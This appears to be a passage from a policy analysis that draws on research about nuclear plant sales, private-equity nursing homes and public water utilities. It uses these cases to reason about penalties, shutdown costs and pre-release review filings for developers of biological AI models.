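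The study's measures of safety included fires, radiation doses to workers, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and "initiating events", which are unplanned interruptions to a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction. Safety did not worsen after the plants were sold and may have improved, even though they generated considerably more electricity. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

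Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners were careful because shutdowns were expensive. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so nearly every hour of operation earned a large profit at market prices. The utilities, by contrast, could generally recover their costs through regulated prices, so they may have had less reason to avoid shutdowns or restart quickly.

This study compares two ways of paying for electricity, not government and private owners. A "public utility" in the United States is often a company with shareholders. The finding is relevant to biological AI because it isolates one commercial incentive, the wish to keep a plant running, which might also make a company careful with a model.

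Later work has weakened the result. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods in research on initiating events. They found that a sale had a much smaller effect, which was statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal. Even Lei and Tsai's results show no sign that the sales made reactors less safe, which was the original fear.

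The benefits of competition may not extend to other countries either. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) extended the earlier American research on output to reactors around the world. The effect of restructuring electricity markets on reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Reliability isn't the same as safety, but Hausman thinks the pursuit of reliability led owners to take more care.

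### Nursing homes

Nursing homes are the clearest case of for-profit owners doing worse. More than two-thirds of American nursing homes are for-profit. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) reports that ample research has found lower quality of care in for-profit homes and in chains than in non-profit ones.

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied nursing homes owned by private equity funds, which buy companies and usually aim to resell them at a profit within a few years. These homes took in lower-risk patients, so a simple count of deaths would have made them look safer than they were. After adjusting for how patients and homes were matched, the researchers estimated that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. NBER's *How Patients Fare When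 Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* reports that an earlier version of the study, covering more than seven million patients between 2005 and 2017, estimated a 10% increase in deaths.

The estimate compares private equity owners with other owners, many of them also for-profit, so it doesn't measure the advantage of non-profits. But it shows that a stronger push for profit can lead to more deaths in an industry that already has inspections and care standards.

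Water and nursing care probably differ because cost-cutting affects quality differently in each. Sorensen Montoya describes earlier economists' theory that private owners have more reason than public ones to cut costs. Quality can rise if they do so by installing better equipment, but it falls if they use less of something that customers can't easily judge. A frail patient can't tell whether a nursing home's night shift is one nurse short, and may find it hard to leave anyway.

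Biosecurity review looks more like nursing home staffing than water filtration, because it is easy to cut and a customer who buys a protein design gets the same design without it. Unlike a nursing home resident, that customer isn't the person at risk, so a company has less commercial reason to keep the review than a nursing home has to keep its nurses.

### Fining a public developer

Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that a fine would have less effect on a national laboratory or public university than on a company. In the formula for when review is worthwhile, S, the penalty for skipping review, depends on the chance of being penalized. If a company faces an expected fine of $250,000 and a public developer is 20% less likely to be fined, the public developer's expected fine is $200,000, only just enough to cover the cost of the review. Government immunity from many lawsuits widens the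 gap between the penalties that public and private developers can expect.

Public water utilities are an imperfect parallel for academic developers, because a town can't do without water but can do without a particular professor's model. A funding agency can stop one grant without closing anything essential or going to court. Threats of very large penalties are less credible. The 2026 policy on pathogen research allows the government to cut off a whole university's federal life sciences funding for up to five years, but officials who depend on that university for cancer research might hesitate to do it. On this evidence, a modest penalty on the project would probably change more behaviour than a ruinous one on the institution.

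The Department of Energy pays for the national laboratories' models and also wants the results, so any penalty it imposed would fall on a project it needs. The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, doesn't run the water systems it regulates.

### The cost of a shutdown

A fault can shut down a nuclear reactor, and the owner then loses money whether or not anyone issues a fine. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour, each day offline costs the owner $960,000 in revenue. Much of what prevents small faults also helps prevent large ones, so the owner's interest in reliable output overlaps with the public's interest in safety.

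Biological AI has very little of this overlap between safety and reliability. A model that helps someone make a virus more transmissible is doing what its developers trained it to do, and the service stays up. A careful biosecurity review would find none of the faults that annoy paying customers.

A government could create the missing cost by ordering a hosted model offline. In June 2026, for example, US restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw two language models. A company that earns $1 million a week from a hosted protein model would lose five times the price of the $200,000 review in one week offline. The threat would have no effect on a university that earns no money from its model. It also fails for open weights, whoever published them, because nobody can recall the copies.

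Hausman also thinks an owner might skip repairs at a plant that is about to close, because the owner has no future profits there to protect. A start-up running out of money likewise has little future profit to protect when it decides whether to publish its model weights.

### Outside inspectors

Hausman's argument relies on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She considers strict safety rules necessary in any case, because limited liability means the owner would not bear the full cost of a catastrophe. In the United States the regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, which licenses reactors before they run and inspects them once they are running.

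The licensing stage is the better comparison for biosecurity review. Inspectors can still order repairs to a reactor that was licensed too easily, but for an AI model with open weights, only the check before release can prevent harm.

According to *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, 2017), each French department with a nuclear station has had to fund a local commission since 2006 that monitors the station and tells residents what it finds. The study used a natural experiment to separate the effect of this monitoring from other differences between stations. More monitoring made managers comply better with the rules on reporting safety events, but it had no effect on the care they took over safety. If journalists or non-profits monitored biological AI developers in the same way, the developers would probably publish more about their reviews, but the reviews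 themselves might not improve.

An inspector's strength also depends on politics. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Congress and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own leaders directed the commission to put the safety of existing reactors first. In 2026 the commission is revising its rules to work faster and more consistently, and the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), an American energy policy group, warns that the changes must not damage public confidence in its independent oversight. If the commission lost the power or will to close plants, private owners would have less reason to be careful.

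Most biological AI models have no inspector. The government bodies that test AI mostly test frontier language models, usually with the developer's agreement. GAO can audit federal laboratories but has no authority to license models.

An inspector of biological AI developers would also have less to measure. Inspectors can sample smoke and arsenic, and a reactor fire leaves damage, but a skipped model review leaves no physical trace. If nobody misuses the model for ten years, it may have been harmless, attackers may have been few, or the developer may have been lucky.

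Regulators can count omissions if they set a deadline for the required action. A missed water sample leaves no physical trace, but it appears in a federal database because the law sets a due date for each sample and the state notices when one doesn't arrive. A rule requiring developers of high-risk biological models to file a review before release would work the same way. An inspector with a list of new models could find the missing filings in an afternoon, although judging the filed reviews would take much longer.
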